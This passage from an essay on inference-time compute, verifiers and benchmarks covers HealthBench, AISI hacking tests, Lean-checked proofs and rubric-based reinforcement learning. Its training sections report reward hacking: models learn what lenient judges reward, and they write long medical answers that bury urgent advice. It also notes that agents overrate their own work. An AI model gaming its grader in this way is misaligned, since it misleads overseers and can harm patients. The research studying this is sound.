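Grading errors add to the problem. McFadyen and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with those of two stronger models, using answers on which the stronger models roughly agreed. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.239, on a scale where 1 is full marks. They argue that these errors don't explain the gain from parallel attempts, because scores were about as often too high as too low and so the errors cancel. Such errors do cancel in an average score, but coverage requires only one success in ten attempts, so errors that raise a score matter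 more than errors that lower it.

Suppose that ten answers all deserve a score of 0.20. If the grader's errors are independent and follow a bell curve, each answer has a 23 percent chance of reaching 0.38, and there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of the ten does. The real effect is likely to be smaller, because the errors cluster on particular questions. This problem hardly arises on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-4o-mini accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, although it also rejected 12 percent of the correct ones.

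Even a perfect selector can't supply a point missing from every candidate. Chen and colleagues found that most of the marks Kimi-K2.6 lost on HealthBench were for omissions. They then trained the model on new examples of what it tended to leave out, which raised its score on the hard questions from 0.222 to 0.372. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) used physicians' rubrics to steer small models while they were writing. With eight candidates, this improved complex clinical answers by up to 26.5 percent. The rubric lists what a good answer must include, which an ordinary user's question does not.

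Longer thinking before a single answer can raise scores on HealthBench. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 22.8 percent on HealthBench Hard at low effort and 30.0 percent at high effort. The smaller gpt-oss-20b rose from 9.0 percent at low effort to 12.9 at medium, then fell to 10.8 at high. On the mathematics competition AIME 2025, going from low to high effort raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 50.4 to 92.5 percent without tools. McFadyen and colleagues ran every model at high effort from the start, so their curves don't show any gain from raising it.

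The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) points out that longer answers tend to meet more of the criteria, so a higher score may not mean better advice. The choice of grader can also affect the score more than the effort setting does. *MeditronFO* (2026) used a different grading model and scored gpt-oss-120b at low effort 11.6 points higher on the hard questions than OpenAI had, while going from low to high effort had added only 7.2 points.

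In McFadyen and colleagues' results, HealthBench scores at full budget were also almost unrelated to model release dates. The rank correlation was 0.07, compared with 0.73 to 0.87 on Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and TerminalBench. If HealthBench scores, with this grader, hardly reflect ten months of progress in AI, they may also fail to reflect improvements from extra compute.

### Results that don't fit the common explanation

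The claims about these results became firmer as they were retold. McFadyen and colleagues treat the weak gains as a result of their experimental setup and say that other tools or ways of dividing the budget might do better. They suggest that compute helps where a task gives a model productive uses for it, such as searching, revising, using tools or checking its own work. AISI's blog post singles out checking. Its main text says that gains "may be weaker" where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy, but a footnote states without qualification that compute helps little where feedback is weak or absent. A news summary, The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, repeated the firmer version.

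SWE-Bench Pro seems to contradict that version, because a test suite grades every answer but the average score hardly rose beyond 16 million tokens. Faulty tasks may be part of the reason. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits the benchmark's 731 public tasks and estimates that about 30 percent are broken. Some tests check for details that the instructions don't mention, and others pass incomplete work. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable, in some cases because the tests require the exact class names of the original code.

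If the 100 tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' sample resemble the rest, success rates of about 70 percent may be close to the highest most models can reach, although the best models have scored 80.3 percent on the full public set, perhaps helped by the lax tests or by memorised solutions. A test with a hidden requirement can reject every reasonable solution, unlike a checker that rejects some correct proofs at random. The agent also can't run these tests while it works. The flat curve is therefore poor evidence against the weak form of the claim, but it does show that grading with a test suite isn't enough for compute to help.

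On Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose by 8.3 points even though the models had no tools and, in one condition, no feedback. Giving credit for any correct answer inflates the scores, but McFadyen and colleagues report that their findings about larger budgets also held when they counted only the last answer. Extra guesses therefore probably don't account for the whole rise, which is further evidence against the strong form of the claim.

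AISI uses HealthBench to illustrate the explanation, but it may be the benchmark that fits worst. If its curve were flat only because feedback is missing, providing feedback should make it rise. When McFadyen and colleagues told the model after every answer how many points it had earned, the larger budget added 0.5 points instead of 0.1, and feedback had no significant effect on eventual success.

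This result doesn't rule out the weak form, because the feedback was poor. The score came from an unreliable grader and didn't show which criteria the answer had missed. A score of 12 out of 40 indicates that something is wrong but not what to add. The error message from a crashed program, by contrast, often identifies the faulty line. The amount of information a check provides may therefore matter as much as whether there is a check at all.

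McFadyen and colleagues offer other explanations for the HealthBench results: the models may lack the necessary knowledge, the judge may no longer register improvements, or the agent program may be poorly suited to the task. Missing knowledge would explain why neither time nor feedback helped. But Chen and colleagues regard the omissions as a habit to correct, and the size of their improvement suggests that Kimi-K2.6 already knew much of what it left out. The scores also had room to rise, since no attempt received full marks, though a noisy judge could still have missed real improvements.

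The lack of tools can't be the full explanation, because scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose without any. It may still matter in medicine. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), a paper by the developers of a clinical assistant that looks up medical sources, reports that the assistant scored 0.68 on HealthBench Hard, against 0.40 to 0.46 for GPT-5 alone.

The agent program may also have limited the models. It gave them chances to replace their answers and stopped them once they repeated themselves, but it never showed them the answers from their other attempts. Having the model merge several answers, the method that worked best for Thomson Reuters on legal and tax questions, could fill in some of the omissions without any feedback.

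## Very large budgets in hacking, software and mathematics

In hacking tests, recent models' scores keep rising far beyond the budgets at which the medical answers stopped improving. Many older models levelled off early because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests by AISI and the security company Irregular on models released before and during November 2025. The budgets were much larger than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. The newer models made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. An average run still cost only around $10, and none reached $60.

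Most of these tasks are practice exercises in which the agent must break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text, which proves that the break-in worked. The system also responds to each command, so the agent learns within seconds whether a step succeeded. In theory, intermediate checks of this kind save the most compute. Longer exercises chain many such steps together. AISI estimates that one of them, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

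AISI has no results for these tasks without feedback, so it can't tell how much of the gain depends on feedback. But feedback alone isn't enough, because older models got the same kind of feedback on the same tasks and gained less from a larger budget.

AISI also estimates each model's 80 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increases the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The upward trend in time horizons across the past year's models is also about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

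Irregular suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost should fall at first as the budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. Calculating it requires someone to count the successes, which the council in our example couldn't do for its memos.

### Rebuilding whole programs

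Software runs can be even longer. The research group Epoch AI developed the *MirrorCode* benchmark with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. The new program's output must exactly match the original's on a set of tests, some of which the model never sees.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, so the model cost about 40 cents to $3 for each hour the engineer would have worked. In the original study, most attempts had a budget of a billion tokens. The current leaderboard allows ten billion tokens and seven days. A single run on one of the largest programs took 19 days and cost $2,600.

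The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 led with 56 percent when the benchmark came out, but that every model failed the most complex tasks. The benchmark's developers, quoted in Clark (2026), estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent. As in the hacking tests, results depend heavily on the model even when the check is excellent.

The check here is unusually good because the original program determines the right output for every input, whereas in most software projects somebody first has to decide what the program should do. The models had probably also seen some of the original code in training. Epoch AI doubts that this explains most of the results, since models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they seemed to remember.

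### What software tests miss

Ordinary test suites are weaker checks. People had screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repairs, in advance. But in February 2026 OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

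As with SWE-Bench Pro, such tests can make extra compute look useless. Memorisation can also flatten the curve, because a model that has memorised a solution succeeds with a small budget and gains less from a larger one.

Tests also miss qualities that matter to a program's maintainers, who might reject working code because it is hard to read or duplicates existing code. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. In the comparison that Anthropic published in November with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1 percent. This score isn't directly comparable with those on other benchmarks, because the tasks differ, and a single score isn't enough to tell whether a larger budget would help.

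### Searches that a score can guide

In mathematics, the role of the check depends on when it happens. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that Wei uses as an example, checks results throughout its search. Language models propose changes to a piece of code, and a user-supplied program scores each result. This search found a method for multiplying two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known 1969 method requires.

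Many mathematical questions don't allow this kind of search. One is the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. It held that the number of edges on the shortest route between any two corners is at most some polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, recalls leading an online collaboration that tried to settle it in 2010. In November 2026 OpenAI published a disproof by one of its models. The smallest counterexample it constructs has 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to a figure Huiberts got from an AI model and reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. No computer could build and measure such a shape, so checking the disproof means examining its argument.

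Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If OpenAI's agents had used Lean to test each idea, their proofs would be strong evidence that a near-perfect check helps large searches succeed. If they used Lean only afterwards, something else must have guided the search.

### When Lean entered the work

OpenAI's own accounts mostly describe Lean as a later step. According to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), the model first found the arguments, using about $2,000 worth of tokens for all ten problems. People then prepared the papers with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean only after that.

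The most detailed account is OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The problem is whether the equations for fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The system proved that they can, even when the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, and the proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours and used a different model, GPT-6 Astra.

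During the search, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, read stored web pages and ran code. OpenAI's staff also steered them by giving different groups different versions of the question, some asking for a proof and others for a disproof. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. Since the agents could run code, they could in principle have tested individual steps in Lean, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they did.

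Work on local smoothing, a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus, followed the same order. OpenAI's model found a proof on 18 October 2026 and the Lean version was ready the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The Hirsch disproof also has a Lean version, but less is known about how it was found. OpenAI has not disclosed the prompt, the compute used or how much people steered the work, as Faisal (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*.

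Some proofs had no Lean version when they came out. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. It had no special program for searching through proof strategies, and outside mathematicians checked the result. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* introduced hundreds of results, many with Lean versions and others without one yet. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 problems with results out of about 4,000 attempted. Only 42 percent of the 372 had a complete Lean proof.

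The average result in that release used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's compute, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. These figures seem to cover only the successes. If each failed attempt cost as much as a success, the cost per success would be almost eleven times higher.

### What the proofs show about checking

These cases count against the idea that AI succeeds in mathematics only because it can use a formal checker to find out which attempts work. But they don't refute the strong form of the claim, because the Navier–Stokes agents could run code and people judged which directions were promising. OpenAI also didn't compare searches with and without a checker, so nobody knows whether Lean would have shortened them.

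Even without Lean, another agent can check a written proof for gaps using only the argument and known mathematics, while judging a policy memo may require waiting to see what happens in the world. For one successful proof, OpenAI prompted the model to divide the work among up to 64 agents. Scientific American describes such cooperation as a known way to reduce false proofs and invented references.

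A very large compute budget doesn't remove the need for a final check. In February 2026 OpenAI submitted proofs for a set of research problems called First Proof, and even after hearing from experts, it could say only that at least five were probably correct. The notes for the October release include the warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

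Lean's clearest contribution is to let people rely on a proof they haven't read. Huiberts, who works on the theory of optimisation, believed the Hirsch disproof because it had a Lean certificate, without looking at the argument. Such certificates used to take a great deal of work to produce. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, cites a 2005 estimate that translating one page of an undergraduate textbook into formal code took a working week. Inference compute has now greatly reduced the work of checking a proof this way. Lean also helps with the translation, since it immediately rejects a faulty step.

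Lean verifies only the formal statement it is given. In December 2026 OpenAI's model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing an exotic sphere, a space with the same overall form as the ordinary four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted the proof that one such sphere exists. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many, which the checked theorem does not cover. Someone must also confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Nobody had yet done this for the results of the October release when Leech and colleagues wrote about it.

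### Do longer tasks simply need more tokens?

The hacking and software curves have a simpler possible explanation. Long tasks need more tokens, just as they need more of a person's time. AISI looked for the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. This minimum rose with the time a skilled person would need, roughly as

tokens ∝ (human time)^α, with α between 0.7 and 1.0

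A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if α is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if α is 0.7. When a benchmark contains tasks of many lengths, each increase in the budget allows the model to complete somewhat longer ones, so the score rises steadily. Task length could also explain the flat medical curve, regardless of whether anyone can check the answers, because a doctor could answer most of those questions in minutes.

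AISI's examples imply a steeper relationship than its formula. It says an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long task takes billions, which is around a thousand times as many. With α at most 1, the formula implies that a 40-hour task should need at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour-long one. This difference determines whether long tasks become more expensive relative to human work.

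Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* centers on comparing a model's cost with a person's cost for the same task. If a model costs a tenth as much as a person on both a short task and a long one, the long task uses more compute, but the model isn't getting better results by spending more on the same amount of work. The essay uses "inference scaling" only for gains that come from spending more relative to the human cost. It predicts that model costs will stay roughly proportional to human costs up to some task length and then rise faster. Its graphs use invented data, so they illustrate the idea but don't test it.

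AISI's time horizons allow a rough test. Going from 2.5 to 50 million tokens is a 20-fold increase. Starting from a horizon of 2 hours, three assumptions give very different results:

| How the horizon grows with the budget | Horizon at 50 million tokens |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the budget | 40 hours |
| As AISI estimated | 14 hours |
| Doubling with each eightfold increase in the budget | About 5 hours |

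The last row uses Redwood Research's guess for tasks that are easy to check, once costs are no longer proportional. AISI's estimate lies between the two extremes. The budget per hour of human work rises from about 1.25 million to 3.6 million tokens, so task length alone probably doesn't explain the gain. However, the calculation uses budget caps instead of the tokens actually used, and the horizons are estimates.

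Checks may matter most once costs stop being proportional. Redwood Research expects that a model can keep improving with more compute on some easily checked tasks, including Lean proofs, even when returns are poor. On other tasks, it may stop improving. Task length could therefore explain part of the rise, and good checks could explain why it continues.

A long task without a good check would help to separate the explanations, but AISI has studied the relationship only in hacking and software. The council's memo, which might take a policy analyst a week, would be such a task. If only length mattered, a model should keep improving the memo up to tens of millions of tokens, just as its results kept improving in the simulated network attack. The improvement should stop much earlier if checks matter too.

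### Using more compute than in training

Newer models gain more than older ones from large budgets on the same tasks, and neither task length nor the ability to check answers explains the difference. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) suggests that newer models have learned to use more compute than they had in training. For example, if training attempts used at most 100,000 tokens, an older model might stop improving at about that length, while a newer one might keep improving at a million. Tillman calls this compute extrapolation and believes that AI companies began to master it only within the past year.

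To keep a few unusually long training tasks from distorting the measure, Tillman sets the boundary N so that 99 percent of training compute went to tasks using no more than N each. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope p compares the gain beyond N with the gain that the earlier trend predicts:

measured performance at C = f(N) + p · [f(C) − f(N)]

Here C is a budget larger than N, and f is the curve fitted to budgets up to N. If a model scores 40 percent at N and the trend predicts 60 percent at ten times N, an actual score of 50 percent gives a slope of 0.5. A slope of zero means the extra compute does not raise the score.

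The results from AISI and Irregular fit this idea, but outsiders can't confirm it because they don't know how much compute companies used per task in training. The newer models may simply have trained on longer tasks. They may also be better at managing a long history or recovering from mistakes, and these skills could be what makes extrapolation possible.

Tillman expects compute extrapolation to go further in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where a model can easily recognise partial progress. This is a prediction rather than a measured result, but it agrees with the weak form of the claim and with the theoretical advantage of checking intermediate steps. If Tillman is right, large budgets will become useful in more fields as models learn to recognise small differences in quality.

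## Training on checkable tasks and building checks for the rest

Tillman's prediction depends on models learning to recognise small differences in quality, and they would have to learn this mostly in training. If a model makes poor use of two million tokens on the council's memo, one reason may be that its training never rewarded it for using them well.

### How rewards teach long reasoning

RLVR works in rounds. The model writes several attempts, often eight, at each of a batch of problems, and a program gives every attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, then compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

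advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training step makes the tokens in the right attempts slightly more likely and those in the wrong ones slightly less likely, and the next round begins.

This procedure can teach a model to reason for longer, even though it doesn't require long reasoning. Suppose the model rechecks its work in half of its attempts, and gets 40 percent of those right, compared with 20 percent of the others. The attempts with rechecking will have a positive advantage on average, so the model becomes more likely to recheck. Kim points out that a model gets more reward if it can identify a wrong solution and backtrack, so RLVR encourages it to represent internally whether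 its current answer is correct. The model still has this rough internal check when people use it without an answer key, which may be why longer thinking helps on mathematics problems even without feedback.

The model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts get the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes training recipes that drop such problems. If the model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, about a third of groups of eight attempts will contain both right and wrong ones. At 0.1 percent, fewer than one group in a hundred will. RLVR therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. The primer also raises the possibility that RLVR works mainly by increasing how often the model writes solutions it could already produce. In that case, training would turn high coverage over many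 attempts into high accuracy on a single attempt.

Policy memos have no such reward. A model can learn from examples what a good memo looks like, but without a reward, training never favours deliberation that improves the memo over deliberation that makes no difference. On this account, gains from extra inference compute stall on open-ended work partly because of how developers have trained models so far, and a usable reward could remove the stall. Outsiders can't easily test this because they don't know which tasks the leading companies train on.

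### Answer keys and rubrics

The simplest way to make a task checkable is to write down the answer in advance. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that training on final answers took models from poor results to near-perfect scores on mathematics competitions such as AIME within a year.

An answer key's main weakness is that it rewards right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Shao and colleagues found that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs, and often judge wrong proofs valid even when the flaws are obvious. A better score after training also doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the key. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models improved substantially even with spurious rewards.

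Where no single answer exists, developers can train against a rubric. An LLM judge decides whether a response meets each criterion (s = 1) or not (s = 0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this way on medical and science questions. One version learned from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another from a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models that had no influence on the training graded the same responses. The panel members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human graders agree with each other.

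With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to accept and measured what share all three panel members rejected. This share rose during training with the weak judge, from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science, but stayed between 15 and 28 percent with the strong judge. A judge that was too generous by the same amount throughout training would not produce this pattern. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains that a fixed bias shifts a judge's scores by a constant amount, so it can't make one judge's curve rise while another's falls.

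The judge wrongly accepted criteria in three ways, about equally often. It accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, read into the answer something it didn't state, or accepted a related topic in place of a specific claim. If a rubric for the council's memo asked how the city would pay for exemptions for disabled drivers, a memo that only mentioned exemptions might pass. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions.

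### Learning what the grader rewards

A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still train a model to give worse answers. When the panel of three models used the rubrics, it chose the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge over the untrained model's on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without a rubric, the same panel chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent. On seven-point scales, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

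A likely reason is that criteria rewarding an answer for containing something carried 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight, while criteria penalising errors or unwanted material carried only 8.6 percent. An expert can list the facts an answer should mention much more easily than all the ways it could mislead.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger reversal and examined its cause. After rubric training, Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which test whether an answer makes the right decision for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

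The weighted sum lets a model make up for one missing decision with several easy points. To measure this incentive, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed:

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

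Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so by comparison, deleting the key advice barely lowered it. Cutting the answers by 42 percent did not change the physicians' score, so length was not the main problem. Grouping the same criteria, and counting a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered a third of the loss. The full method also adds a clause to each group that cancels its points for serious failures, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the rubric score to 35.0 and the physicians' score to 36.8, which is still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

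An LLM applied the physicians' criteria in these tests, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The harm depends on the subject. In blind comparisons without a rubric, two judges preferred the untrained model in medicine but the trained one in writing and dialogue, and disagreed about science.

A model trained to imitate ready-made answers to the same medical prompts avoided the collapse. It ended with a higher score than the untrained model on the physicians' criteria and beat the rubric-trained model on HealthBench. Setlur and colleagues' theorem favors training with a verifier over imitation, but it assumes that the verifier rewards the right thing.

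*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general problem with a simple model:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Training raises whichever part of the score is easiest to raise. Best-of-N selection has the same over-optimisation problem, but training changes the model itself, so the effect carries over to every new task. For example, the judge in *OPD Before RL* (2026) could give high scores to answers that merely asserted that they met the requirements. It often gave full marks to every response to a prompt, so the rubric couldn't distinguish the responses and the resulting advantages were zero.

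### Verifiers trained to find faults

A judge might do better if developers trained it specifically to grade. Shao and colleagues did this for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then trained a verifier to write an analysis of a proof before scoring it. The closer its score came to the mathematicians', the higher its reward.

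A verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score and justifying it with faults that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. Adding the meta-verifier's rating to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. The meta-verifier also produced both quality figures, so they are weaker evidence than grading by mathematicians would be.

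The next step was to train a model that both writes proofs and checks them. At first, when Shao and colleagues asked a model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They changed the reward to

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

with a further requirement that the output have the right format. A model that writes a worthless proof and says so, with accurate reasons, gets 0.24. If it calls the same proof perfect, it gets nothing. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. Admitting an error therefore pays better than bluffing, and finding and fixing the error pays best.

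The resulting model, DeepSeekMath-V2, could use a very large amount of inference compute. For the hardest problems, it wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, 4,096 analyses in all. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses, favouring those that reported faults, and wrote a revised proof for every pair. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 of its analyses, for at most 16 rounds. The model had no answer key or formal proof checker during this search. Mathematicians graded the best proofs afterwards. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

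The experiment shows that developers can build a check that makes extra compute useful, although newer systems have gone much further in mathematics. Repeated checking helps because a single analysis often misses a subtle flaw. If each analysis has a 10 percent chance of finding it and the analyses are independent, all 64 will miss it only about once in 850 cases. Repetition can't correct for flaws that the model consistently misses, as was also true of the judges that Buvanesh and colleagues tested. Reassuringly, the model usually identified the real faults in the proofs it couldn't complete.

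Shao and colleagues also used this method to label new proofs for training, and in the last two rounds it replaced the human graders entirely. But the process began with experts who could score a proof by reading it, whereas no expert can tell from the council's memo alone how much the charge would reduce traffic.

### Does the skill carry over?

Developers might not need a separate check for every field if the reasoning that models learn on mathematics and code also works elsewhere. In one discouraging result from mathematics, models that had learned to get final answers right still wrote invalid proofs and failed to notice the errors, although the two tasks require much of the same knowledge.

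Results are mixed on tasks less similar to mathematics and code. Thinking helped models recall facts and raised gpt-oss-120b's HealthBench score, but it didn't reduce the cognitive biases that Kraishan measured. Developers trained all of these models on many kinds of material, so none of the results can be credited to training on mathematics and code alone.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a cleaner test of transfer in the opposite direction, from rubric-graded science questions to multiple-choice ones. Rubric training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GPQA from 42.9 to 49.8 percent. Training the model to imitate ready-made answers instead lowered its accuracy to 31.0 percent. Skills learned through rewards can evidently carry over to a different task format, at least within one subject.

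High scores on standard benchmarks don't guarantee good professional work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on Epoch AI's own tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 percent of the rubric points on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's combined index of AI capabilities.

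Progress can also be uneven among open-ended tests. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 5.5 is still slightly ahead of Fable 5.2 on two tests where a judge evaluates finished work, though Fable 5.2 is far ahead on freelance projects. To isolate the effect of checkable training, a developer could train one copy of a model only on mathematics and code, then have people compare its open-ended answers with the original's at several inference budgets.

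### Freelance work that people judge

The freelance projects come from the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI developed. It gives agents 240 real commissions, such as redesigning an engagement ring in 3D or animating an advertisement for a tree-care company. Human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they find the agent's work at least as good. No automatic check decides the outcome, yet the rate has risen quickly:

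| Model | Automation rate | Known conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | Original set-up |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Claude Cowork agent program |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | New set-up, up to $50 per project |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | New set-up, up to $50 per project |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | New set-up, up to $150 per project |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% | Anthropic's comparison, November 2026 |
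| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Same comparison, high effort |

The figures up to Fable 5 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the later ones from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The number of projects on which the best agent matched professionals rose from six to 99 in 13 months.

This is strong evidence that progress is possible before a program can grade the finished work. It is weaker evidence about inference compute, because the models, tools and budgets all changed. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the Center for AI Safety gave agents over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to act as a critic. Even if this new set-up caused the whole doubling between those two models, about an eightfold increase would remain out of the total 16.5-fold increase.

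Most of that remainder is probably due to better models. Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same agent program. Its spending cap was three times as high, mainly because its tokens cost more. But the Center chose the caps so that most projects would finish without reaching them, and a higher cap makes no difference to those projects.

A better model may also use more compute. On a different set of tests, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model wrote 275 million tokens at its highest effort setting, compared with a median of 72.8 million for similar models. If Fable 5.2 also works longer on freelance projects, some of its lead comes from inference compute that older models might have wasted. Measuring that share would require running the same model at several budgets, and the Center for AI Safety says it plans to study this.

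The critic is one reason to expect that budgets matter. Agents tend to overrate their own work, so the critic opens the files, compares them with the client's instructions and sends them back until it approves the work or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety says this improves the results and makes additional spending more useful, but gives no figures. If so, an imperfect check during the work can help even when only people can judge the final product, as the weak form of the claim predicts.

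Longer hacking and software tasks need more tokens and are harder to complete. On the Remote Labor Index, however, task length explains little, because the success rate stays level or rises slightly with the time a professional needed. Models take minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators. It built an LLM judge that opens both pieces of work in real applications, and adjusted the judge's threshold until its pass rate matched the human rate of 3.3 percent for four earlier models. The judge then overrated two newer models. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3 percent for human evaluators, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3 percent. It still ranked the models in nearly the same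 order as people did, so it was useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often a client would accept their work.

In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. To notice this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, and current AI models are still weak at operating 3D software.

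## Medicine

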